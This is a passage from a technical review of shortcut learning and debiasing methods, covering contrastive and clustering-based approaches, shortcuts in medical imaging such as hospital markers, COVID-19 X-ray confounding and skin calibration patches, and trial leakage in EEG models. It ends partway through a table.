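A contrastive loss can also train the biased model. *SelecMix* (2022) reports that a deliberately biased contrastive encoder predicted the biased attribute more accurately than earlier biased models, including those trained with the generalised cross-entropy loss used in *Learning from Failure*.

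### Texture as the suspected attribute

Sometimes the biased attribute is unlabelled, but one can make a good guess about what kind of attribute it is and build a biased model that has access to little else. For example, ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture. BagNet-18 classifies an image from small patches, so it captures texture but hardly any overall shape.

Hong and Yang's SoftCon uses a biased model to extend BiasCon to unlabelled attributes. It measures how similar images are in the biased model's features, rather than dividing them strictly into same and different attribute. Same-class images count more as positives the more their features differ from the anchor's. Barbano and colleagues similarly used BagNet-18 to compute the weights with which FairKL assigns each sample partly to the aligned set and partly to the conflicting set.

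Their developers tested both methods on 9-Class ImageNet, which merges 42 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The unbiased score corrects for texture. ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, serves as a set of conflicting samples. All rows except FairKL come from Hong and Yang.

| Method | Ordinary test set | Unbiased | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 92.7% | 30.5% |
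| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 89.6% | 29.4% |
| SoftCon | 95.3% | 94.1% | 34.1% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | 95.1% | 94.8% | 35.7% |

The bias on this benchmark is mild, since with standard training the unbiased score is only 1.3 points below the ordinary score. SoftCon's gap is 1.2 points, so its gain looks like a general improvement in accuracy. FairKL's gap is only 0.3 points, which is better evidence of reduced reliance on texture. On ImageNet-A, both methods still misclassify about two thirds of the images.

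*Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* also includes a comparison with SoftCon on Biased-MNIST without attribute labels.

### Clustering into pseudo-attributes

Clustering a biased model's representations can divide each class into more than the two groups given by its errors. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, trained a network to classify hair colour in CelebA and found that faces of the same gender lay close together in its representation, although gender was not a training target. They cluster the samples within each class, treat each cluster as a pseudo-attribute, and train a new model with a separate loss weight for each cluster. The method makes no contrastive comparisons.

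The weight of cluster *k* is its average loss under the new model divided by its number of samples:

$$\omega_k=\frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{N_k}.$$

Suppose the clusters match the bird groups, and the new model starts out predicting from the background with 95% confidence. A waterbird over land then has a loss of 3.00 and belongs to a cluster of 25, while a waterbird over water has a loss of 0.05 and belongs to a cluster of 475. The waterbird over land counts about 1,100 times as much. Once the two losses are equal, the ratio falls to 19, the same as in ordinary group reweighting. A small cluster that the model already classifies well gets little extra weight.

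Seo and colleagues tested this on 22 CelebA attributes, always with gender as the biased attribute. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Blond hair | Heavy make-up | Average of 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.0% | 17.4% | 39.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 34.2% | 30.8% | 21.9% |
| Pseudo-attributes | 82.5% | 39.8% | 69.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.9% | 21.4% | 69.7% |

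On average, the pseudo-attributes match Group DRO, which used the true gender labels. The low scores for Learning from Failure may reflect tuning more than differences between the methods, because Zhang and colleagues quote 77.2% for it on blond hair, more than twice the figure here.

Clusters alone do not guarantee high accuracy on the worst group. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GEORGE, an earlier method that runs Group DRO on clusters, reached only 54.9% on CelebA's worst group.

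### Low-rank regularisation of self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder has no class predictions to use as pseudo-labels, so Park and colleagues make an encoder biased in a different way. They noticed that representations vary along fewer directions when the training data are more biased. Their measure is the effective rank,

$$\rho=-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i,$$

where σ̄<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th singular value of the matrix of representations, divided by the sum of all singular values. It is zero when the representations vary in only one direction, and ln *d* when they vary equally in *d* directions. On coloured digits, effective rank fell as the share of aligned images rose.

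They then turned the observation around and forced the rank down to make a model more biased. If *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between features *i* and *j* across a batch, the added loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2 .$$

Minimising this loss makes the features redundant, so the encoder can encode little information. On biased data, it mostly keeps the biased attribute. The loss needs no labels of any kind.

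Classifiers trained with the rank loss misclassified many more conflicting images than ordinary classifiers did, which made those images easier to identify. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% aligned images, an ordinary classifier misclassified only 0.06% of the conflicting training images, because it had memorised the rest. With the rank loss, the share rose to 51.4%. On Waterbirds, it was 11.7% for ERM, 48.8% for JTT's first model and 55.0% with the rank loss, but only 54.8% of the images misclassified with the rank loss were conflicting.

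The full method, DeFund, trains two encoders with SimCLR, one ordinary and one biased by the rank loss. It then trains a linear head on the biased encoder and treats the samples this head misclassifies as likely conflicting samples. Finally, it trains a head on the ordinary encoder, giving those samples extra weight. The table gives accuracy on conflicting samples, with unbiased accuracy in brackets.

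| Task | SimCLR | SimCLR, upweighting its own errors | DeFund | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biased by age | 36.4% (66.3%) | 53.0% (64.6%) | 59.5% (70.6%) | 63.8% (69.4%) |
| Race, biased by gender | 56.3% (74.2%) | 58.3% (74.5%) | 63.7% (74.9%) | 71.2% (77.6%) |
| Heavy make-up, biased by gender | 46.9% (69.8%) | 50.1% (70.4%) | 58.4% (73.1%) | 62.4% (74.7%) |

In the age task, upweighting the ordinary encoder's errors accounts for 17 of the 23 points gained on conflicting samples. The biased encoder contributes more in the other two tasks. Both encoders stay frozen while the heads train, so the improvement shows that SimCLR had encoded the intended features but the biased head used them poorly. JTT, which trains the whole network with labels, still does better on conflicting samples. Park and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on conflicting test samples, so the absolute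 figures are probably too high.

Another experiment used a digit dataset with two biased attributes. The colour on the left agrees with the digit in 99% of training images, and the colour on the right in 95%. Learning from Failure corrected for the left colour but then relied on the right one. When only the right colour conflicted with the digit, its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. The rank-based method scored 97.0% on those images and 79.1% when only the left colour conflicted, but fell to 18.3% when both did.

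### What the data cannot determine

All these methods assume that the feature a biased model prefers is the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot confirm this assumption. Their example has a two-valued label and two features, the shape of a digit and its colour:

| Features that match the label | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
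| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In one, shape determines the label with 25% noise, and colour is a spurious feature that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the other process, colour determines the label with 15% noise, and shape is the spurious feature, matching the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the two halves are mixed, no algorithm can determine which process generated the data. The general theorem is that an alternative of this kind exists for any such mixture, as long as the spurious features are related to the label.

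Lin and colleagues built both datasets from MNIST and tested each model on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses the errors of an ERM model to infer environments (subsets with different correlations), then learns features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has the same aim but must be given the true environments.

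| Method | True environments given | Test accuracy, colour spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the intended feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL performs well when colour is spurious but badly when colour is the feature the model should use, and ERM does the reverse. Only the method given the true environments performs well in both cases.

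The environments help because they show which relation is unstable. In the process with spurious colour, the best log-odds weight for colour is ln 4 = 1.39 in one half of the data and ln 9 = 2.20 in the other, while the weight for shape is ln 3 = 1.10 in both. Lin and colleagues show that other recorded information, such as the time or place of each observation, can replace environment labels under certain conditions. Their method uses this information to divide the data into parts whose separate heads would differ as much as possible, and trains the encoder to make that difference small.

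Group labels in a validation set also provide information about the biased attribute. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that methods that infer groups in the training set still need these labels to specify which biases to address.

### When the biased attribute is hard to learn

The shape-spurious dataset also has a biased attribute that is harder to learn than the class. An ERM model learns the colour, which is the intended feature, so its errors are mostly noisy labels rather than samples with an unusual shape. Correct-N-Contrast would treat images with the same label but different colours as positives, and pulling them together would erase the feature that the classifier needs. With clean labels, the ERM model would make no errors, and the method would find no positives.

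Attributes of intermediate difficulty cause a less obvious failure. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied networks on artificial data in which the intended and spurious features were both functions of several inputs, each +1 or −1. Some were "staircase" functions, based on the sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> and so on, which a network learns one term at a time. The network learned the early terms of both features during the same period. Stopping training early therefore never gave a model that had learned only the shortcut, and the model's errors did not separate aligned from conflicting samples. Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods relying on early learning of the shortcut can fail completely here.

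A harmful attribute need not be much simpler than the class. In experiments, a spurious feature almost as complex as the intended one considerably slowed learning of the intended feature. An attribute can therefore do harm even when it is too complex for a biased model to isolate.

Recent methods use more evidence about the attribute. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds groups from how samples cluster, estimates a representation for each class that does not vary with the bias, and updates the classifier. It reports an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM on four image and text tasks and one medical dataset. The method explicitly relies on a "strong spurious assumption" about the features.

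An attribute that is hard to detect in one representation may be clear in another. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each class separately in several feature spaces and combines the results. It reports consistent improvements in worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, language, speech and medical imaging. Because the method uses no attribute labels, it still depends on assumptions about which divisions are spurious, even if several feature spaces agree on them.

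In other work, people make that judgement. In *SpurCon* (2026), experts pick a few example images for each value of the suspected attribute. The method averages the representations of each set into a prototype and uses the prototypes to assign attribute labels to the remaining images, without training another model. These labels guide a weighted supervised contrastive loss. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) replaces numbered clusters with readable logical rules, so a person can check whether a rule describes a shortcut before using it to define groups.

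## Medical images: shortcuts found and debiasing tested

The biased attributes in medical datasets come from how hospitals work and how researchers collect images, whereas researchers deliberately added those in Waterbirds and the coloured digits. Patients with a disease may come from one hospital and healthy people from another, so the two classes also differ in scanner, image processing and patient age. Staff mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter whose style varies between hospitals, and they often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. Treatment can also reveal a diagnosis, since many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed.

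These biases are natural, so researchers have to find out what the network should ignore, usually by testing the model on images from another hospital or by editing the images. In Colored MNIST, they know exactly what it should ignore because they injected the colour bias themselves.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network, on data from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both.

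The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Pooled test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
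| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals looks excellent on the pooled test set, yet it is hardly better than the single-hospital models within either hospital. The pooled score is high because it also compares patients from different hospitals, and the hospital alone says a lot about the diagnosis. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and counts ties as half right, therefore has an AUC of

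$$0.91\times0.80+\tfrac12\,(0.91\times0.20+0.09\times0.80)\approx0.86 .$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test set, without looking at a single X-ray.

Pooling did not make the model worse elsewhere. Its score at Indiana was the highest of the three, although the margin of error is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The danger is that someone would expect the model to score 0.93 at a new hospital.

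To test the cause, Zech and colleagues created a bias by choosing which real patients to include. Each training cohort had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled test set. Changing the rates to 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other improved the pooled score but not the score at Indiana. With those rates, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.71.

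A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Networks could also tell which department within Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray, and inpatient wards and the emergency department can differ in how many patients have pneumonia. The cohort experiment is stronger evidence that the pneumonia model relied on such cues, because it changed the disease rates and measured the effect on that model directly. Labeling differences could also have caused the drop between hospitals in the first comparison. Two different text-analysis programs and a team of human curators produced the three hospitals' labels, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing everywhere.

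### COVID-19 radiographs from separate sources

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often with all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with a DenseNet-121 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their Dataset I took its COVID-19 cases from a repository of 408 images from scientific publications and websites, and added 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Dataset II came from Spain's Valencia region, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. The researchers expected less bias in Dataset II because its sources were more alike.

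| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost about half of its performance above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, when tested on the other dataset, and the second lost about 60%. Drawing both classes from one region did not help because the positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

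The direction of the X-ray beam is a shortcut that can work on one dataset and fail on another. The beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the images in Dataset II's positive source but only 4.7% of those in its negative source. A rule that labeled front-to-back images positive would have an AUC of about 0.77 on Dataset II. In Dataset I, front-to-back images were more common in the negative source (40% against 26%), so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43, worse than guessing.

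DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of COVID-19 in Dataset II reduced it. The stricter definition counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the model trained with it scored 0.97 internally and 0.74 on the other dataset.

To find the cues, they used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. They also trained generative networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

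A highlighted region only suggests what a model relies on, so DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand to test this. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raises the probability from about one in a million to one half. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still clearly positive. Random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, also raised the prediction. These edits show that the model relied on particular cues, but a few edited images are not enough to establish how often each cue decides a diagnosis.

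Testing at a second hospital can also miss a shortcut. Networks trained to recognise the beam direction or the patient's sex remained accurate on images from the other dataset. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a model that uses the patient's sex will keep part of its accuracy at the second one. An AUC of 0.76 on outside data is therefore an upper estimate of what the model had learned about the lungs.

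Janizek calls this design "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. The source and the diagnosis match perfectly, so Group DRO, BiasCon and FairKL lack the bias-conflicting samples they need. Adversarially removing information about the source would also remove information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and Janizek advise in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases.

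A later comparison by Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports this advice. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months. They tested both networks on X-rays from the University of Wisconsin and from two multi-hospital collections, BIMCV and MIDRC.

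| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the lower internal score performed much better on all the external test sets. An internal AUC of 1.00 is suspicious in itself, because X-rays often fail to show the disease.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues suspected that classifiers might be using image contrast and sharpness as shortcuts. Both depend on the X-ray machine and its software, and covering up markers or cutting out the lungs removes neither. To look for such differences between classes, the team randomly split 46,894 X-rays of healthy patients into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because every patient was healthy, the network learned to detect the change in contrast or sharpness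 rather than disease. In the Henry Ford data, these detectors could barely separate positive from negative images, as expected if the two classes had similar contrast and sharpness.

On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 images from others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with an AUC of 0.81. On the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC data, the detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56. COVIDx therefore has a natural bias in both sharpness and contrast. It may also have other biases, so these results do not establish how much of the COVIDx model's failure comes from these two.

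The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones almost perfectly. Adding synthetic images to a rare group could therefore introduce a new shortcut if they make up most of that group.

### Coloured patches in skin images

Dermatologists sometimes place a coloured patch next to a skin lesion to calibrate the camera's colours. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues studied images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

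This natural bias is one-sided because every lesion photographed with a patch is benign, but among images without a patch, the share of malignant lesions rises only from 11.5% to 19.5%. A classifier therefore cannot solve the whole task using the patch, but it can label almost half of the benign images correctly without examining the lesion. The most serious error would be to label a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. Ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal this risk because no malignant lesion appears with a patch in the training or test data.

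Nauta and colleagues therefore created the missing cases. They trained a standard network, VGG16, then copied patches from benign images into malignant test images. They discarded images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361. For the opposite test, they removed patches from benign images with inpainting, in which another network fills a gap with plausible skin. To check that inpainting alone did not disturb the classifier, they also filled random areas in images that had never contained a patch.

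The classifier partly relied on the patches to recognise benign images, and adding patches to malignant images significantly increased the number it missed. Nauta and colleagues froze the network's pretrained feature layers and trained only the final classification layers on skin images, so the shortcut arose in those final layers without retraining the encoder.

To fix this, they removed all patches from the training images by inpainting and retrained the classifier. Reweighting would not have worked because no malignant image had a patch. Editing needs no such image, but it requires knowing what the attribute is and where it appears. Sharpness, unlike a coloured patch, cannot be cut out because it affects every pixel.

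### Classification with the relevant region masked

A more general test removes the part of the image that doctors need for the diagnosis. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, which also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative Spanish images. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with only the lungs visible, and on images with the lungs blacked out. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs, while others were rectangles around them, which hide their shape and more of the surroundings.

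Even with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out in training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The images without lungs therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than these three facts, which themselves predicted it better than chance.

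Networks trained on full images also did better when shown only the area around the lungs than when shown only the lungs. For three of the five conditions, including pneumonia, their AUC on the lungs alone was near or below 0.5.

Some of these results can be explained without shortcuts. Fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and may lie outside a tight mask, and the heart is not part of the lungs. A network that has only seen whole X-rays may also fail on a pair of lungs against a black background because the image is so unfamiliar. Performance recovered when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the lungs, so elements near the lungs mattered. The high scores for pneumonia with the entire rectangle removed are harder to explain by anatomy.

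The same test gave different results for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc at the back of the eye. The test used 1,345 photographs from Chákṣu, a collection of images taken with three cameras.

| Visible in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
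| Everything outside the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc, as they should. However, a mask's outline also shows the disc's size, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one of the two classes, the AUC of the network trained on discs reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Masks can therefore introduce a shortcut, and the AUC of 0.78 for the exact outline may be partly due to disc size.

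### Contrastive training for brain age

*Contrastive learning for regression in multi-site brain age prediction* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022), also from the developers of FairKL, applies contrastive training to a natural medical bias, the differences between sites that scan brains. The task is to estimate a person's age from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Researchers use the gap between estimated and actual age as a possible sign of disease. A scanner that makes everyone's brain look three years older would distort that gap, and networks trained on scans from many sites largely overfit to differences in scanner maker, magnetic field strength and scanning protocol.

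SupCon needs classes, and dividing age into bins would make some people of nearly the same age negatives for each other. A contrastive loss can avoid this by giving every pair a weight that falls as the age difference grows, for example

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>j</sub> are the two ages and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The loss for anchor *i* is then

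$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\ne i}w_{ik}}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)} .$$

If the weights were 1 within a class and 0 elsewhere, the loss would be SupCon. With σ = 5 years and an anchor aged 30, a person aged 32 has a weight of 0.92, one aged 40 has 0.14, and one aged 60 has a weight near 0. The 2022 paper compares several contrastive losses for regression and proposes a new one.

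Weighting pairs by age does not by itself remove the influence of the scanner. If one site scanned students and another scanned pensioners, nearly all highly weighted pairs would come from the same scanner, just as most SupCon positives in the bird example share a background. The encoder could then lower the loss by recognising the scanner. Sites with a wide mix of ages reduce this problem because they supply pairs of people of the same age scanned on different scanners.

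A probe's accuracy at predicting the site from the representation is also hard to interpret when participants' ages differ between sites, because age alone helps identify the site. Suppose two sites scan equally many people, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 40 at one and from 30 to 50 at the other. A probe given only the true age can identify the site 75% of the time. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the representation had lost information about age. The error in predicted age at sites absent from training is therefore an important second measure.

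OpenBHB, a large collection of brain scans from many sites, is a benchmark for this problem. Its challenge is to train a model that predicts age without being affected by site-related noise. *Contrastive learning for regression in multi-site brain age prediction* reports the best performance on the challenge at the time, and *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) continues this research. Success on brain scans may not extend to the COVID-19 collections, because one site can scan people of many ages, while each of those collections supplied only one diagnosis.

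### Guiding a classifier towards the lungs

More recent methods tested on chest X-rays try to control which parts of an image a classifier uses. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss, without contrastive comparisons. Both penalties need an outline of the lungs during training but not afterwards.

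The first penalty uses a class activation map, a heatmap of the regions that support a prediction. If *H*<sub>in</sub> is the total heat inside the lungs and *H*<sub>out</sub> the total outside, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ H_{\text{out}}-H_{\text{in}}).$$

The first penalty is zero once half of the heat lies inside the lungs, so a marker in the corner can still contribute to the prediction. The second penalty applies to the lungs. The method blurs them to weaken texture, shuffles tiles to disrupt shape, or halves their brightness, and penalises the network if one of these changes affects the prediction much more than the others. This discourages dependence on brightness alone, but does not ensure that the texture or shape comes from disease. Blurring also alters sharpness, which can be a shortcut too.

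A DenseNet-121's F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The images came from a database that combines several hospitals and collections. The training and test images came from the same mixture, so a shortcut that identifies the source would help on both.

To balance the dataset, the researchers expanded its 1,345 images of viral pneumonia to 5,000 by adding altered copies. They then split the images into training and test halves. Unless they kept all versions of an X-ray together, the network trained on other versions of many test images. The improvement may be real, but the score is weak evidence of how the network would perform at a new hospital.

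An earlier version of the idea, *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), trains a second network to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from lung outlines, while the classifier learns to make its heatmaps resemble the outlines. This guidance is suited to shortcuts outside the lungs, such as side markers and arrows. It cannot remove a scanner's effect on how the lungs look, and it could harm classification if the evidence for a disease lies outside the lungs.

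### Age, sex and race

A patient's age often has medical meaning, unlike a hospital's marker style. DeGrave (2021) gives the example of a network that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. He says that the shortcut "is not wrong per se," but that the association is unexpected and not transparent.

Bayes' rule shows when such an inference helps. The odds of disease after seeing an image equal the odds for the patient's age group multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose a faint shadow has a likelihood ratio of 3.

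| | Disease rate | Probability after seeing the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, age 30 | 2% | 6% |
| First hospital, age 75 | 20% | 43% |
| Second hospital, either age | 10% | 25% |

At the first hospital, a model that uses age is more accurate than one that ignores it. If the second hospital uses the same model without adjustment, the model still gives the younger patient 6% when the correct figure is 25%, and could miss the disease. Age is then a shortcut, like the bird backgrounds, because its association with the label has changed.

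Age and sex also affect how an image should be read. Some brain shrinkage is normal at 80 but worrying at 40, and normal heart size differs between men and women. An encoder stripped of all information about age and sex could lose the ability to make these distinctions, along with any sign of disease that resembles ageing. Giving the model age as a separate input is often safer, because doctors can then see its effect and adjust it to local disease rates. The encoder can still estimate age from the image, so the final predictions still need testing by age group.

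Classifiers that use demographic information can also make more errors for some groups than others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on chest X-rays and text, using five public datasets from different countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and especially in Black women. These gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. The model's representation also contained more information about attributes such as race than radiologists could read from the same images. The model may therefore have used demographics as a shortcut, but the larger errors could also come from too few training examples or less reliable labels for those groups.

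*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined such shortcuts in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting a model's use of demographic information reduced the differences between groups on data like the training set. This advantage often disappeared at new hospitals, so the best correction at one hospital was not reliably the best at another. At the new hospitals, models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer.

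Randomly altering the training images is one simple way to reduce that information. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation made race and other demographic attributes harder for a model to detect in medical images and improved fairness. However, a change in contrast that hides a patient's race could also hide a faint shadow on the lung.

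## Physiological signals: subject, session and trial shortcuts

A single recording of brain or heart signals can supply hundreds of training samples, whereas a hospital may have only one or two X-rays of a patient. An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltages that reflect brain activity. An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the heart's electrical activity, and each of its leads shows that activity from a different direction. Researchers usually cut these recordings into segments a few seconds long and train a network to classify each one.

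Segments of one recording share much more than the property of interest. They come from one person and one session, during which the electrodes stay in place. Many experiments also divide a session into trials, continuous stretches in which the task stays the same. The person, session and trial can each act as a biased attribute because the label often stays constant throughout a recording.

### Leakage between segments

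In *Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction via Two-Stage Training*, Shin, Choi and Lee (2026) give two reasons why EEG segments recorded close together in time resemble each other. Brain activity is correlated with itself over seconds to minutes, and the electrical contact between electrode and skin drifts slowly. If the correlation fell by a factor of *e* every two minutes, it would be 0.96 between segments five seconds apart and 0.05 between segments six minutes apart. A network can therefore recognise which stretch of a recording a segment comes from, whatever the person was doing at the time.

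This matters when researchers split recordings between training and test data. Suppose ten patients with a disease and ten healthy people each provide a ten-minute recording, or 120 five-second segments. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the segments to training, the network trains on about 96 segments from every person in the test set. A network that only recognises the 20 people can match each one to the diagnosis in the training data and score 100%, but it would score 50% on 20 new people. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test samples reaches the network during training.

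Overlapping segments make leakage worse. Shin and colleagues use five-second windows that start one second apart, so consecutive windows share four seconds of signal. They prevent direct overlap between training and test data by dividing each recording into separate stretches before assigning windows, but their results show that this precaution isn't enough.

The right split depends on the intended use. A hearing aid that learns from its owner has to work in new trials with the same person, while a diagnostic model has to work on new patients.

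### Trial identity in EEG-guided speech extraction

Shin and colleagues studied networks that receive the mixed sound of two people talking at once, along with a listener's EEG, and are meant to output only the voice the listener is attending to. A hearing aid could use such a network to amplify the speaker its wearer wants to hear.

Selection accuracy is the share of segments in which the output is closer to the attended voice than to the ignored one, so guessing gives 50%. The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) measures sound quality in decibels. At 10 dB, the wanted signal has ten times the energy of the distortion.

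In the KUL dataset, 16 people listened to Dutch stories in eight trials of about six minutes each, with a different speaker in each ear. Each pair of speech recordings was used in two trials, and the listener attended to a different recording in each, so the sound alone does not reveal which one was attended.

The team tested NeuroHeed, a recent network for this task, within and across trials. For the within-trial test, they used three quarters of every trial for training and the rest for validation and testing. For the cross-trial test, they assigned each trial to a single set and kept speech from the training trials out of the other sets. NeuroHeed identified the attended speaker in 86.9% of segments within trials, but in only 37.6% on unseen trials, with a standard deviation of 36 points between runs.

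Accuracy below 50% probably results from the way the trials are paired. The validation and test trials in each run contain the same mixture with opposite targets. A network that ignores the EEG and always picks the same voice would be right on one trial and wrong on the other. If training keeps the version that does best on the validation trial, as is usual, that version will tend to fail on the test trial. This explanation fits the result when the team tested NeuroHeed on all eight trials of new listeners. Every mixture then occurred with both targets, and accuracy was 50.04%, varying by 0.05 points between runs.

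To find out what the EEG encoder had learned within trials, the team froze it and trained a linear probe to identify the trial each segment came from. The probe was right for 55.4% to 75.7% of segments, depending on the trial, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight trials. Because the listener attends to one speaker throughout a trial, a network that recognises the trial can predict the target speaker from it.

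To test whether NeuroHeed relied on trial identity, Shin and colleagues mismatched the EEG and the sound in two ways. They first replaced each test segment's EEG with EEG from the same trial, recorded at least 30 seconds earlier or later. They then trained and tested a new network on data in which the EEG and the sound came from different trials.

| EEG given to NeuroHeed, within trials | Selection accuracy | SI-SDR |
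|---|---|---|
| Recorded with the sound | 86.9% | 12.1 dB |
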